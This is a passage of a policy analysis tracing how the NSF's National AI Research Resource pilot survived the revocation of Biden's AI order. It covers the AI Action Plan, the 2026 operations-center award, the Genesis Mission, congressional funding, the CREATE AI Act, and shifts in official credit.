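Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued his own order of 23 January, published in the Federal Register (2025). It told three of his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with, or might obstruct, the new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

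The pilot fell within this review because NSF had launched it to comply with Biden's order. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed it. Trump's order does not mention NAIRR, and there is no sign that NSF suspended the pilot. NSF kept approving new projects that spring.

Trump's order gave OMB 60 days to revise two of its memos, including the one that required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers. OMB replaced both in April 2025, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026). Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers, but with a new focus on adopting AI.

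The pilot fitted the new policy more easily than those memos did because it gave researchers access to computing and did not regulate anyone. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for 2026, says the agency will "continue to support" the pilot and presents NSF's AI work as serving Trump's January order.

NSF also kept most of the pilot's original design. Its NAIRR page for 2026 still lists four areas of work, including NAIRR Secure and NAIRR Classroom. The theme of the first call for applications was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and "interpretability, security and trust" remains one of NAIRR's four goals.

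### From the pilot to an operations center

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policy actions, on 23 July 2025. Three of the recommendations involve NAIRR, according to the text reproduced by the policy database AGORA in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The most important is to "build the foundations for a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" that can connect more researchers and educators to AI resources. Another is to work with technology companies to widen access to their computing, models and data through the pilot.

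The third recommendation concerns how researchers buy computing. Large cloud companies often want long contracts that most academics cannot afford. The White House proposed a financial market where people could buy computing for immediate or future use, as they can with commodities, and named the pilot among the bodies that could help develop it.

None of the three recommendations includes a budget. The word "lean" also suggests a much smaller resource than the $2.6 billion one the Task Force had planned.

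NSF called for proposals to run an operations center on 2 September 2025, 41 days after the White House published the plan. In NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the agency offered one award of up to $35 million over up to five years, or about $7 million a year. It set three limits on how the winner could use the money:

- The center "will NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" that researchers use for their projects, though it may run supporting equipment.
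- It cannot use the money to run competitions that select and fund computing resources for NAIRR.
- It cannot use the money for research projects of its own.

The center can therefore make computing easier to find and use, but it cannot buy more or pay others to supply it. Its $7 million a year is 11% to 13% of the $55 million to $65 million that the Task Force planned for operations alone. This comparison slightly understates the funding for operations, because NSF was also paying separate teams to run parts of the pilot and expected the center to work with them at first.

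The pilot's planned two years ended on 24 January 2026, eleven days before proposals for the center were due. NSF kept the pilot going in the meantime and continued to add projects.

On 1 September 2026, NSF awarded the full $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, the two centers will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, train and support users, and set up a forum for user feedback. They will also take over suitable functions from the pilot.

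The award is linked to the planning that predated Biden's order. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas center, and Michael Norman, a professor at UC San Diego, were members of the NAIRR Task Force.

Government Executive (2026) described the pilot as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. That is the intention, but long-term funding is not guaranteed. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, around September 2028. It may then renew the award for another five years, depending on performance, NAIRR's priorities and available money. In its call for proposals, NSF wrote of a "potential transition to a long-term national capability".

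### The larger programs around NAIRR

Because the center cannot buy computers, NAIRR's capacity will depend on donors and on other federal programs, including NSF's $100 million program for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs will bring together research institutions, governments, companies and philanthropies to expand access to computing within a region and train people to use it. NSF expects the center to coordinate with the hubs, which are funded separately.

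NSF's large computing facility in Texas, which will house Horizon, is another. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asked for $81.45 million to continue building the facility. That is more than eleven times the operations center's average yearly funding, though the facility will serve all of science.

The Genesis Mission is much larger than any of these. Trump began it by executive order in November 2025, aiming to use AI to double the productivity of federally funded research within a decade. It started at the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. The White House said in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that more than 15 agencies would now contribute research awards, datasets and facilities. The government had selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration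 steers $5B toward AI research*.

The $5 billion is not a budget for NAIRR. Under the Genesis Mission, agencies support work on scientific challenges that the government has chosen, whereas NAIRR gives researchers tools for projects they propose themselves. However, NSF said in its *Dear Colleague Letter*, which invited researchers to align their proposals with the Genesis Mission, that researchers on projects it funds could apply for resources from both NAIRR and the mission's own platform. This could give some researchers more computing than NAIRR can offer, but it could also increase demand for NAIRR's machines, which already far exceeded supply.

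Officials now describe NAIRR as part of the Genesis Mission. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations center, told Bruch the center was specifically aligned with the mission. NSF said its commitments to the mission built on its investments in the pilot. The largest is $400 million over four years for a network of 20 automated laboratories, about 14 times as much per year as the operations center receives.

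The Department of Energy is also building the American Science Cloud, a platform for sharing AI models and scientific data with researchers. Congress gave it $150 million in 2025, over four times the operations center's five-year award. Its purpose overlaps with NAIRR's, so it could become either a useful partner or a competitor for funding.

### NAIRR in Congress

NSF's 2026 budget request protected AI while cutting most other spending. The administration proposed $655 million for AI across the agency, 3% more than in 2024. But the share for the computing directorate, which runs NAIRR, would have fallen by 17%. NSF's main research account would have lost $4.2 billion, or 58% of its 2025 funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

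Congress rejected the cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, 3% less than the year before, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities. For 2027, the administration again asked for $655 million for AI, about a sixth of its proposed discretionary budget for NSF of just under $4 billion.

Neither the 2026 AI chapter nor the overview of the 2027 request gives a separate figure for NAIRR. NSF can therefore support NAIRR without a dedicated appropriation, but it can also spend less on NAIRR without a vote in Congress.

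Cuts elsewhere at NSF could hurt NAIRR even if its own funding stayed level. An allocation does not pay for the research itself, so fewer people could use one if NSF made far fewer grants.

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR more secure by establishing it in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the current version, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

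A unanimous committee vote is encouraging but does not guarantee a law. The same committee approved an earlier version in September 2024, but Congress never passed it (Axios, 2024). Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader AI bill that would include NAIRR, according to Roll Call (2026). That bill would override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious than sharing computers with universities. Including NAIRR in the bill could give it another way to pass Congress or tie it to the dispute over state laws.

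Even if Congress passed the CREATE AI Act, it would still have to appropriate money. NSF began turning the pilot into a longer program without either step, as FedScoop noted when the agency called for proposals.

### How official credit moved

NSF credited Biden's order when it launched the pilot. Later official documents credit other sources.

| Date | Document | What it credits or cites |
|---|---|---|
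| January 2024 | NSF's launch announcement | Biden's order |
| September 2025 | NSF's call for an operations center | AI Action Plan |
| January 2026 | White House report on Trump's first year | AI Action Plan |
| 2026 | NSF's NAIRR page | 2020 law and AI Action Plan |
| September 2026 | NSF's award announcement | None of these |

The White House report calls Biden's order "disastrous" and says it hindered innovation. A few pages later, it lists "Scaling Up the National AI Research Resource" among the administration's achievements. It describes the pilot as the work of 15 agencies and 28 private partners but doesn't mention that it began under Biden. It also says the pilot helped produce Olmo 3, a family of fully open AI models. NSF's NAIRR page correctly says that the White House recognized the pilot in the report.

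In a paper for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) traced NAIRR to the 2020 law, an effort the committee itself had led.

The Action Plan deserves some credit for the operations center, since NSF's call repeats the plan's wording about a "lean and sustainable" operation. But the call came 41 days after the plan, which is a short time to design a national program, so NSF had probably started earlier. It had probably also begun preparing the pilot before Biden's order, so both White House documents seem to have given official backing to work already under way. Each administration had a reason to credit its own policy, so official statements are weak evidence of what caused the pilot.

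### What the pilot's survival can show

Supporters of Biden's order could argue, with some justification, that it created a program durable enough to survive a hostile successor. Trump's officials inherited a working program with hundreds of projects and dozens of partners, and extending it was easier than starting one. Without the order, they might have inherited only the Task Force's report.

The order did little to make the pilot last, since it set no budget, minimum term or plan for what would follow. The pilot continued because NSF kept running it, partners kept contributing and the new administration found it useful. Much of the original computing capacity, including the Summit supercomputer, did not last. NSF has mainly kept the system for sharing resources and the partnerships and experience behind it.

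The pilot's survival after the revocation shows that it did not need the order in 2025, when it was already running. Critics could go further and conclude that it never depended on the order, but whether NSF needed the order to launch the pilot in January 2024 is a separate question. The planning before October 2023 is better evidence on that.

The pilot's survival is slightly relevant to whether the order was necessary. Although the Trump administration opposed Biden's order, it wanted NAIRR, and so did members of both parties in Congress. With support that broad, NSF would probably have launched some version eventually. However, Trump's officials may have supported NAIRR partly because the pilot already existed and had users in nearly every state. In that case, their support was partly a result of the order and cannot show that the order was unnecessary.

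The pilot's survival is also a poor guide to what happened to the rest of the order. Trump's advisers were looking for actions that conflicted with his policy, so the programs most likely to survive were those he would have been willing to start himself. OMB had to replace its memos on government use of AI within months, even though most large agencies had complied with the first.
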